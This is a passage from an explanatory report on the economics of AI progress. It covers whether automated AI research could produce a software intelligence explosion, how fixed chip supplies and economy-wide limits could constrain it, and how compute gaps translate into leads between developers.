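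The inputs behind this margin are weak. The value of k comes from 15 tasks that took people between four and 18.5 hours. Fitting the same formula to all tasks longer than one hour gives a k of only 0.52. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli takes it from a model of the wider economy. Either using the lower k or setting σ to zero, so that no task can make up for another, reduces r_C to about 1.4. Doing both reduces it to about 0.5, and the condition fails.

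### What the simulations show

To see how these uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of inputs from ranges based on the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but did not become efficient fast enough. In 7% the opposite happened, and in the remaining 7% both conditions failed.

Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of a software intelligence explosion. The percentage depends on how wide the chosen ranges are and how the inputs vary within them. Someone who gave more weight to faster estimates of efficiency growth would get a higher figure from the same model. The data are also noisy and come from past AI development, so they could not support a precise probability even if the model were exactly right.

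Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Most of the uncertainty also comes from efficiency. Learning only the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth.

The central estimate of 1.07 is weak evidence about which side of the threshold the true value of r_E is on, because the published rates vary so much. If only the scale-independent gains count, r_E is about 0.1. If inference became more efficient as fast as Ho thinks training has, tenfold a year, r_E would be about 2.7. The estimate also depends on how effort is measured. Tadepalli counts only staff, but if experiment compute is included, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, effort grows 3.2-fold a year and r_E falls to 0.8.

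### Why the two calibrations differ

The survey-based calibration gives a feedback strength of about 0.56 (1 × 6.5 × 0.087, in log units), below the threshold of one. Tadepalli gets 1.07 for the weaker of the two conditions, just above the threshold.

Both papers put the returns to research at about one, so their disagreement lies elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues divide growth in training efficiency by growth in all research inputs, whereas Tadepalli divides growth in efficiency, mostly of inference, by growth in staff. Using Cunningham and colleagues' numerator with Tadepalli's denominator gives 1.28, and the reverse gives 0.84, so the two estimates agree partly by luck.

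The survey and Tadepalli's model differ on how much research effort grows when AI improves. If effort grows as A^γ, where A is algorithmic efficiency, the survey implies a γ of about 0.56, so doubling A raises research effort by a little under 50%. In Tadepalli's model, once AI does nearly all the tasks and capability keeps pace, doubling the efficiency of AI researchers doubles research effort.

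This is largely a difference between the present and the long run. Cunningham and colleagues measure the response while people still do much of the research. Tadepalli's conditions describe the response that continued automation leads to, and the model can fall short of acceleration for some time before then. Suppose human researchers do the work of L people, AI systems do the work of X people, and humans still share some of the tasks AI can do. Total research effort in Tadepalli's model is then L + X. Making AI 1% more efficient adds 0.25% to that total if AI supplies a quarter of it, and almost 1% if AI supplies nearly all of it. Both papers could therefore be right, because feedback could be too weak for acceleration today and strong enough later.

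The two methods also differ in how they treat AI with better judgement than any human. On the index-based approach, if an AI chose research directions so well that every experiment became more useful, b would rise. Tadepalli counts this only as greater efficiency at the task of choosing directions, so his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. That could make its conditions for an explosion too strict. But the model also leaves out experiment compute. If automated researchers had to wait for chips to test their ideas, doubling their number would not double the research, and an r_E just above one would not be enough for an explosion.

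## Would a fixed supply of chips hold automated researchers back?

AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a promising change helps, and training takes chips. If AI systems supplied a million extra researchers overnight and the number of chips stayed the same, the new researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. Tadepalli accepts that a shortage of compute for experiments could limit progress.

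### How developers use their research chips

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Final training runs took 10% of that, and the rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Final runs took 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the computing operations performed than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do, as jobs fail and researchers need time between runs.

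Automated researchers could wait a long time for chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that about half its compute that year went to research and training. As a rough calculation, if 90% of that half went to experiments, nearly 800,000 chips were available for them, less than one for each of a million automated researchers. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, these chips could complete about 6,000 experiments a year at 10^24 operations each, 1% of the size of the largest training runs. Each researcher would get one such experiment every 160 years. With experiments a thousand times smaller, each would get about six a year.

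The automated researchers would also need chips to run on. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. It doesn't give the starting share, but that must have been below 1%, since the share can't exceed 100% now. Growth that fast soon takes chips away from experiments. OpenAI could also move chips from serving customers to research, but if the two uses are about equal, this would only double its research compute, and it could do so only once.

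### Labour and compute in one equation

Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If L is research labour, human or automated, and E is experiment compute, research effort is

R = (θE^ρ + (1 − θ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where θ is the weight on compute and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling of θ^(1/ρ) × E, however many researchers there are. When σ is above one, ρ is positive, L^ρ grows without limit, and so does research effort. At exactly one, the formula becomes R = E^θ × L^(1−θ), which has no ceiling either.

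The table gives labour and compute equal weight, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) does. L, E and R all start at one, and then labour increases while compute stays fixed.

| σ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 1,000 times the labour | R with a million times the labour | Ceiling on R | r needed for acceleration at 1,000 times the labour |
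|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 17 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none | 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none | 1.03 |

The table's value of 0.71 is close to an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI researchers have used that estimate to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon die out. If AI research worked the same way as manufacturing, even an unlimited number of perfect researchers would raise research effort less than sixfold.

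The last column shows that a fixed chip supply can stop progress from accelerating well before research effort reaches its ceiling. Its figures are for a case in which AI does all the research labour and that labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, A. At a σ of 0.83, once labour has grown 1,000-fold, another 1% of labour adds only 0.2% to research effort, so the returns to research, r, must exceed five for progress to keep accelerating. Even at the starting point, where 1% more labour adds 0.5%, r must exceed two, which is more than most published estimates.

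Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the long-run conditions for acceleration. If σ is above one, the threshold is still r > 1, even with a fixed supply of experiment compute. If σ is exactly one, r times labour's weight must exceed one. Ho and Whitfill's essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers this case with a weight of two thirds on compute and one third on labour, so r would have to exceed three.

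If σ is below one, research effort levels off, and the score eventually grows only with the logarithm of time, as it would with a constant research team. Acceleration could last only if ideas became easier to find as efficiency rose. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the estimates of r may be too high for a fixed supply of chips, because they come from years when compute was growing fast.

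### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the way AI companies divide their money between people and compute. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible should choose its inputs so that

ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of this line is σ. Suppose compute becomes four times cheaper relative to labour. With σ at 0.5, the company doubles its compute per employee, and compute's spending relative to wages falls by half. With σ at two, it buys 16 times as much compute per employee and spends four times as much on compute relative to wages.

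They collected data up to 2024 on DeepMind (from 2014), OpenAI (from 2016), Anthropic (from 2022) and DeepSeek (from 2023). Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and compute prices from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. Wage data came from financial statements, job postings and salary websites.

In the baseline version, the estimated σ was 2.58, so labour and compute were good substitutes. Compute had become far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose.

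But a trial run that was informative in 2016 may be useless for improving a model thousands of times larger. So in an alternative version, Whitfill and Wu replaced experiment compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, which is proportional to E/T, where T is training compute. This reversed the result. Training runs had grown faster than compute had become cheaper, so the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute instead of switching to relatively cheaper labour. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

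| Data and method | σ, baseline | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the baseline estimate of σ in the checks is 0.89, whereas the main baseline estimate is above one. The standard error of the 0.89 estimate is about 0.1, so the true value could be above or below one. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling at around 300 times the present research effort, which is still very different from having no ceiling.

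The data on experiment compute are the weakest part. Companies don't publish these figures, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiment compute was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures for the same company and year imply that it was about nine times the compute of the final runs, presumably because OpenAI counts many experiments as training. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also keeps the number of frontier-scale experiments each company could run constant in the data, so the estimate for frontier-scale experiments reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute.

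The baseline is also questionable, because adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the result enormously. It should have made little difference if raw compute were the right measure. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Do better algorithms shorten the queue?

Forethought's strongest reply is that research depends on the number of experiments, not the amount of compute they use. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given capability. They can also run twice as many automated researchers, if running models becomes more efficient at the same rate. Both inputs in the production function then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

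This fails if the experiments have to scale up with the best models. Developers tend to use better algorithms to train more capable models with the same compute, so an experiment at 1% of the scale of the largest run still uses 1% of that run's compute. As Whitfill and Wu note, a fixed stock of chips then can't run more of these experiments than before.

On a logarithmic curve, whether experiments must keep up with the frontier can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose the slope is 6.5, so that each ECI point needs 17% more effective compute, and r is 1.25. Suppose also that no work is duplicated and there is enough labour that only experiments limit progress. Because ideas get harder to find, each point gained through better algorithms then takes about 13% more experiments than the last. If experiments on models of today's capability remain useful, each point also lets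 the same chips run 17% more experiments, which more than makes up for the extra 13% needed, so progress accelerates. If experiments must keep up with the frontier, the chips can run only as many as before, and each point takes 13% longer than the last. In that case, after 24 points, the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a point would take 19 times as long as at the start. At a slope of 4, it would take about 120 times as long.

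A developer that raised its score by training on more chips would face a similar problem. Each point gained would increase the compute needed for a frontier-scale experiment by 17%, so running the same number of these experiments after a 24-point gain would take 40 times as much compute.

The truth may lie between these cases. Suppose efficiency has to quadruple before the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments. With σ below one, research effort would eventually grow only as the square root of efficiency, and r would have to exceed two.

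Forethought doubts that frontier-scale experiments are a bottleneck. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near the frontier, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. That is fair evidence against the most extreme version of the objection. But the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period, which may have made up for the lost experiments. Part of the measured progress also came from scale-dependent algorithms, which needed the larger training runs.

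### Smaller runs and better judgement

Researchers could also learn more from small runs. Before training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted some of its properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, an example used in Forethought's earlier report on software intelligence explosions. In the queue described above, making experiments a thousand times smaller raised the rate from one every 160 years to six a year.

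But predicting how one method will perform at a larger scale is easier than predicting which of two methods will do better there. A method that loses every small-scale test may still win in the full training run. Transformers, for example, would lose to LSTMs in small enough tests but win at large scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson considers it a crux of the debate whether the key improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

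Even reliable small runs would give only a one-time gain. If researchers can always learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest one, they can do a thousand times as many experiments, but that multiplier doesn't grow as the models improve. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant factor leaves the conditions for an intelligence explosion unchanged. To sustain acceleration, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from ever smaller fractions of the largest run.

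Better judgement could make each experiment more valuable. Automated researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and study every result in far more depth than people have time for. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times faster. Estimates of σ from manufacturing are of little use here because they measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones.

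Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and some of these gains are limited. If one experiment in ten currently teaches researchers something useful, avoiding the other nine gives at most a tenfold improvement. AI researchers with better ideas could exceed that limit by making the useful experiments more valuable, but they would have to keep improving to compensate as the research gets harder.

Forethought also suggests that developers could switch to work that needs fewer large experiments, such as better prompts, fine-tuning, or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and divide up tasks). A shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion only if it held back every such kind of work. This is a good reason to expect some progress on a fixed stock of chips, but these methods may stop yielding gains long before AI is far beyond human ability. Replacing experiments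 with reasoning wouldn't help on a fixed stock of chips. Enough AI systems could in principle work out what a neural network would do without running it, but the reasoning would take far more compute than the experiment.

### How high could the ceiling be?

Forethought reports that economic estimates of σ imply ceilings between roughly two and 100 times the current pace of progress. It considers a ceiling below ten times implausible, because abundant labour could improve experiments in many ways, and its best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and one. It also notes that the economic studies typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio by several orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods tend to find higher values of σ, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise production around the abundant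 input. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

These arguments make the manufacturing figure a poor guide to AI research, but they don't establish a better one. The range from 0.83 to one rests mainly on a judgement about how much unlimited talent could achieve, which is the point in dispute. Forethought also argues that the differences within its range hardly matter until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, when labour has grown 1,000-fold, a σ of 0.83 gives only a third as much research effort as a σ of one.

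Allowing for all this, Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%. It defines one as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. An increase of that size would add about 46 ECI points at a slope of 4 and 75 at a slope of 6.5.

A ceiling of 32 would probably prevent that if experiments never needed less compute. Suppose efficiency is tripling every year, r is 1.25 with no duplicated work, and research effort jumps to 32 times its present level on the first day. After a year, efficiency would have risen only about 70-fold, because ideas get harder to find. But at a slope of 6.5, a 70-fold rise would still add 27 points. That is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which took 29 months to cross with rapidly growing compute.

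## Can the economy keep paying for exponentially more compute?

If the capability score rises only through added chips, steady gains require compute to grow exponentially. Cheaper chips provide some of that growth, but most of it has to come from bigger budgets, which can't grow faster than the economy forever.

Suppose a country spends 1% of its output on AI compute, and that this spending doubles every year while the economy grows by 3%. AI compute would take 10% of output after three and a half years and all of it after seven. If spending tripled every year, it would take all of output in a little over four years. World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* similarly projects that if models keep growing at their current pace, investment in them becomes "totally unaffordable within a decade".

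Once spending on compute stops rising as a share of output, it can grow only as fast as output. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computation each year. If budgets double every year, training compute grows 2.8-fold a year, which adds 6.7 ECI points a year at a slope of 6.5. If budgets grow by only 3% a year, compute grows by 44% a year and adds 2.4 points. At a slope of 4, the same slowdown cuts the yearly gain from 4.1 points to 1.5.

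### How long a slowdown would delay AI

Slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the extreme case in which experiment compute is the only input that limits research. In steady growth, algorithmic efficiency then grows r times as fast as experiment compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at rate g, and the time horizon H rises as effective compute to the power ε, then

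g_H = ε (1 + r) g

where g_H is the growth rate of the time horizon. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

This depends on ε staying constant. To check, Whitfill and his co-authors compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are the same. They estimated ε at 0.45, close to the 0.48 that an index slope of 4 implies. The largest models fell slightly below the line, which may mean that returns diminish.

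The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information. Compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. With this slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the past trend suggests.

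The delay is longer for harder milestones because they are more doublings away, and a slowdown lengthens each remaining doubling. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 14, a milestone three doublings away comes 21 months late, and one eight doublings away comes almost five years late. Diminishing returns would lengthen these delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε fall as compute grows, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

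Their assumption about research rules out a software intelligence explosion. They show that adding human researchers to the equation makes little difference, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. Adding AI researchers could make a much larger difference. In its original paper on the trend, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow progress somewhat. But it also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, which would let AI do month-long tasks sooner.

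Progress since then has been faster than the forecast's starting trend. METR's paper extrapolated from o1's time horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, doubling it every 218 days. That gives about two and a half hours for February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured that model's horizon at almost 12 hours, although few of its tasks are long enough to test such a model well. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, the average since 2023, it would reach a month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

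This doesn't refute the forecast of a slowdown, because the two paths for compute hardly differ until 2028. Ho's observation that recent models improved without much growth in training compute is harder to reconcile with a theory in which compute drives all progress. But total research compute, which the theory also includes, did keep growing.

### When machines do every task, or almost every task

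Budgets could keep growing quickly if AI made the whole economy grow quickly. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), treating AI as a further stage of automation, in which machines take over one task after another from workers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on that paper and describes its two possible outcomes. Growth can explode if AI takes over all the tasks in producing both goods and ideas, or tasks that resist automation can hold growth back.

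With full automation, output no longer depends on the number of workers. If K is the stock of machines and B is the output per unit of machinery, output is B × K. If people invest a share s of output and a fraction δ of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate

g_K = sB − δ

Jones and Tonetti use an investment share of 20%, depreciation of 5% a year and machinery worth two and a half years of output. B therefore starts at 0.4, and the stock of machinery grows by 3% a year. If better technology doubles B, growth rises to 11%, and a second doubling raises it to 27%. As long as research keeps raising B, growth has no upper limit.

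The opposite outcome is called the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did two centuries ago, while factories make most goods with a fraction of the labour, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. In the same way, when machines make some things very cheaply, people spend a growing share of their income on what machines can't make, and the economy comes to grow only as fast as its slowest-improving essential tasks.

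Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links" and calculate how much they matter. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share v of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − v))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks in the whole economy. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country only 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by a little under a fifth, and infinite productivity in all but 5% of tasks would raise it about 3.6-fold.

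A 3.6-fold increase in output would greatly raise living standards but would raise the capability score only a little. If the share of output spent on compute stayed the same, the economy could buy 3.6 times as much compute, which would add about 8 ECI points at a slope of 6.5, as much as recent models have gained in seven months.

### How slow could an economic explosion be?

These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research makes further automation worthwhile. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, simulated growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If the gap is instead 9.5 points, as it has been in the computer industry, simulated income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless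 some essential tasks always need people.

Even that explosion takes decades, because the last weak links hold back growth until machines can do those tasks too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares this with computing. People have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

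The simulated speed depends on how fast automation spreads, and history may be a poor guide to that. In newer results for the fast version, which Jones gives in slides from May 2026, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects at least 30% by then, arguing that AI will automate work sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links.

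Even economic growth of 30% a year couldn't sustain the recent gain of 14 ECI points a year through chip purchases alone. If compute's share of spending and the price of chips stay constant, then at a slope of 6.5, growth of 13% a year adds 0.8 points a year and growth of 30% adds 1.7. Sustaining the recent pace would also require better algorithms and cheaper chips.

### Two weak loops can make a strong one

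*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies how such effects combine. In their model, several research sectors help one another. For example, better software speeds up research on chips, and vice versa. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

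The condition uses a matrix with one row and one column for each stock that accumulates, such as algorithmic efficiency or chips. Each entry gives the percentage by which additions to one stock rise when another stock is 1% larger. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is above one. This eigenvalue is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply a combination of increases without changing their proportions.

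A small example shows why this matters. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and T training compute, and suppose that

dA/dt ∝ (A × T)^0.7

dT/dt ∝ (A × T)^0.4

The first equation describes AI systems that do research, and the second describes AI revenue that pays for chips. For simplicity, we assume chips never wear out.

Neither loop can sustain acceleration alone. If T is fixed and A rises by 10%, new algorithmic gains rise by only about 7%, so the percentage growth rate of A falls. If A is fixed and T rises by 10%, additions to the stock of chips rise by only about 4%, so the growth rate of T falls.

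Now let A rise by 7% and T by 4%. Effective compute rises by about 11%. New algorithmic gains therefore rise by 0.7 × 11, or 7.7%, and additions to the stock of chips rise by 0.4 × 11, or 4.4%. Both increases are 1.1 times as large as the increases in the stocks, so both growth rates go up. The matrix is

| | 1% more A | 1% more T |
|---|---|---|
| Additions to A | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Additions to T | 0.4% | 0.4% |

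and its dominant eigenvalue is 1.1. Someone who tested each loop separately would wrongly conclude that progress must slow down.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and his co-authors find that output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti could accept that condition and still expect a slow explosion, because they base their automation rates on the past.

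### Whose budget is it?

Cunningham and colleagues restate the eigenvalue condition as a requirement that three effects sum to more than one. The first is the software loop on its own, the second is the extra training compute and data that more capable AI pays for, and the third is the extra compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. They don't estimate the sum, but the figures given so far allow a rough estimate.

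If the fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's survey is real, the software loop has a strength of about 0.56 at a slope of 6.5. The other two effects depend on how much the budget grows when effective compute rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues note that this budget can be the output of a whole economy or the revenue of a single AI company. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while effective compute has grown 8.6-fold a year at a slope of 6.5. Revenue has therefore grown as effective compute to the power 0.51. For the whole economy, the exponent of 0.05 for output per hour in Merali's experiment is a rough guide.

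The table leaves out data, sets r at one and gives compute two thirds of the weight in research.

| Budget | ECI slope | Software loop | More training compute | More research compute | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company revenue | 6.5 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| AI company revenue | 4 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Whole economy | 6.5 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Whole economy | 4 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

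The combined loops may already be strong enough for acceleration at the level of AI companies, but they are far too weak at the level of the whole economy. This difference can last for a while because AI companies can grow by drawing money away from other uses. Once they account for a large part of all spending, that source runs out and the whole-economy rows apply. Cunningham and colleagues call this the possibility that "we 'run out of GDP'", a phrase from forthcoming work by Basil Halperin.

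The figures in the company rows are probably too high. They are calculated as if all revenue growth came from more capable models, although some of it came from customers who were slow to adopt existing models. They are also based on the assumption that companies can buy more chips without driving up the price, which is reasonable for one company but not for all of them together.

The companies can also spend more than their current revenue, because outside investors finance most of their spending. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation that links AI development to the wider economy, shows how expectations affect investment. It converts investment into effective compute, effective compute into automated tasks, and automation into output, some of which goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time. If automation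 is expected to bring large gains later, it can be worth investing heavily before output has risen much.

GATE also includes factors that restrain this. Expanding chip production quickly costs more than expanding it gradually, and energy limits can slow the build-up. Users can add uncertainty about how much compute automation requires, which may make investors more cautious. The model leaves out both data shortages and algorithms that work better at large scale, and it uses a fixed list of tasks. These simplifications push its results in both directions.

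Investors' optimism can have lasting effects even if it proves excessive. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) argues that AI investment shifts income towards owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income. Those savings can finance further investment, and the chips and data centres remain after share prices fall.

### Spending has run ahead of productivity

Investment has grown as fast as the optimistic models require. A chart by the asset manager Vanguard shows AI investment rising by about 1.1 percentage points of GDP in under four years, more steeply than most earlier investment booms and faster than Vanguard forecast in December 2025. If AI investment is now near 1.1% of GDP and doubles every year, it will pass 5% in a little over two years, around when OpenAI projected that its own compute growth would slow.

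Productivity has responded much less. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found little direct evidence of how much AI capability adds to GDP. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years. In the fast version of the Jones and Tonetti model, by contrast, the economy is growing at more than twice its historical rate by 2030.

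Official figures may understate AI's growth and benefits. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* reports on a paper which finds that conventional statistics show slow growth in the AI sector's money value while its underlying capacity more than doubles each year. Chatbot users also seem to get far more value from the products than they pay for. But compute has to be bought with money, so unmeasured benefits don't enlarge the compute budget unless AI companies find a way to charge for them or the benefits raise output elsewhere.

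Low productivity growth so far is consistent with both sides' models. Jones and Tonetti expect large gains only once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links, and Davidson and his co-authors expect them once AI has automated software research and part of everything else. But the executives' answers are evidence against the view that the economy-wide loop is already strong.

### Why money moves more slowly than software

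An AI company can use a better algorithm in its next experiment and copy a better model onto all its chips within hours. The economic loop is slower because customers first have to adopt a new model, reorganise their work around it and pay for it. Developers then have to order chips, build data centres and connect them to the grid, which usually takes years. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a robot car won a 2005 race run by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

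Local opposition can add to these delays. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years.

The length of a loop's cycle matters as much as the gain from it. If each cycle doubles effective compute, a three-month cycle multiplies it by 16 in a year, while a two-year cycle multiplies it by 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues therefore focus on the software loop when they compare their model with data.

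The economic loop could still decide the outcome if chips limit research, because the ceiling on research effort would then rise as fast as the developer's stock of chips for experiments. New chips would have time to arrive during an explosion that took two to three years, as in the fastest case of the earlier worked example. If the explosion took two to four months, the developer would have to rely on chips it already had or could take from other uses.

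## What do unequal compute budgets change?

If two developers have equally good algorithms but one has more training compute, the logarithmic curve gives the difference between their scores as

S₁ − S₂ = a ln(T₁ / T₂)

The gap in ECI points between two developers depends only on the ratio of their compute budgets. At a slope of 6.5, a developer with ten times the compute leads by 15 points, whether the other has a thousand chips or a million. To halve that gap, the developer with less compute has to cut the ratio from 10 to about 3.2, the square root of 10.

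Dividing the gap by the pace of progress gives the lead in time. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the best reasoning models, a 15-point gap is a lead of about 13 months. If progress were twice as fast, the lead would be only about half a year. The months in the table cover slopes from 4 to 6.5.

| Compute ratio | Lead in points, slope 4 | Lead in points, slope 6.5 | Months at 14 points a year | Months at 28 points a year |
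|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 15 | 8 to 13 | 4 to 6 |
| 100 | 18 | 30 | 16 to 26 | 8 to 13 |

With logarithmic returns, a hundredfold advantage in compute gives only twice the lead of a tenfold one, which may reassure people who worry about a single company or country pulling far ahead. The lead would be larger if some algorithms work better in bigger training runs. It also looks larger on other scales, such as the length of tasks a model can complete. If time horizons keep rising with effective compute as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, ten times the compute lets a model complete tasks three to six times as long.

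### More copies and more experiments

The score measures a single model, not how many copies of it a developer can run. With ten times as many chips, a developer can run ten times as many copies of the same model and ten times as many experiments of a given size. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run millions of copies of it.

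The richer developer can't have both the full benefit of a better model and ten times as many copies, because better models are usually larger and take more compute to run. Under DeepMind's 2022 scaling results, the best size for a model grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. A tenfold larger training run then produces a model about 3.2 times as large, so ten times the chips can run only about 3.2 times as many copies. Similarly, if useful experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the largest training run, the richer developer gets the same number of experiments as its rival, each ten times as large. It has to choose between a model 15 points better than its rival's with about three times the copies, and a model as good as its rival's with ten times the copies and experiments.

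More research also produces better algorithms, which add to the gap in scores. Suppose the richer developer always has k times the training compute and k times the research effort of its rival, and neither learns anything from the other. In steady growth, both developers' algorithms improve at the same rate, which requires R^λ / A^β to be the same for both. The richer developer's algorithmic efficiency is then k^r times as high, and the gap in scores becomes

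S₁ − S₂ = a (1 + r) ln k

If r is one, a tenfold compute advantage produces a gap of 30 points instead of 15. That gap would take years to build up, and it would shrink if the developer with less compute could copy the other's discoveries.

### Buying a capability early

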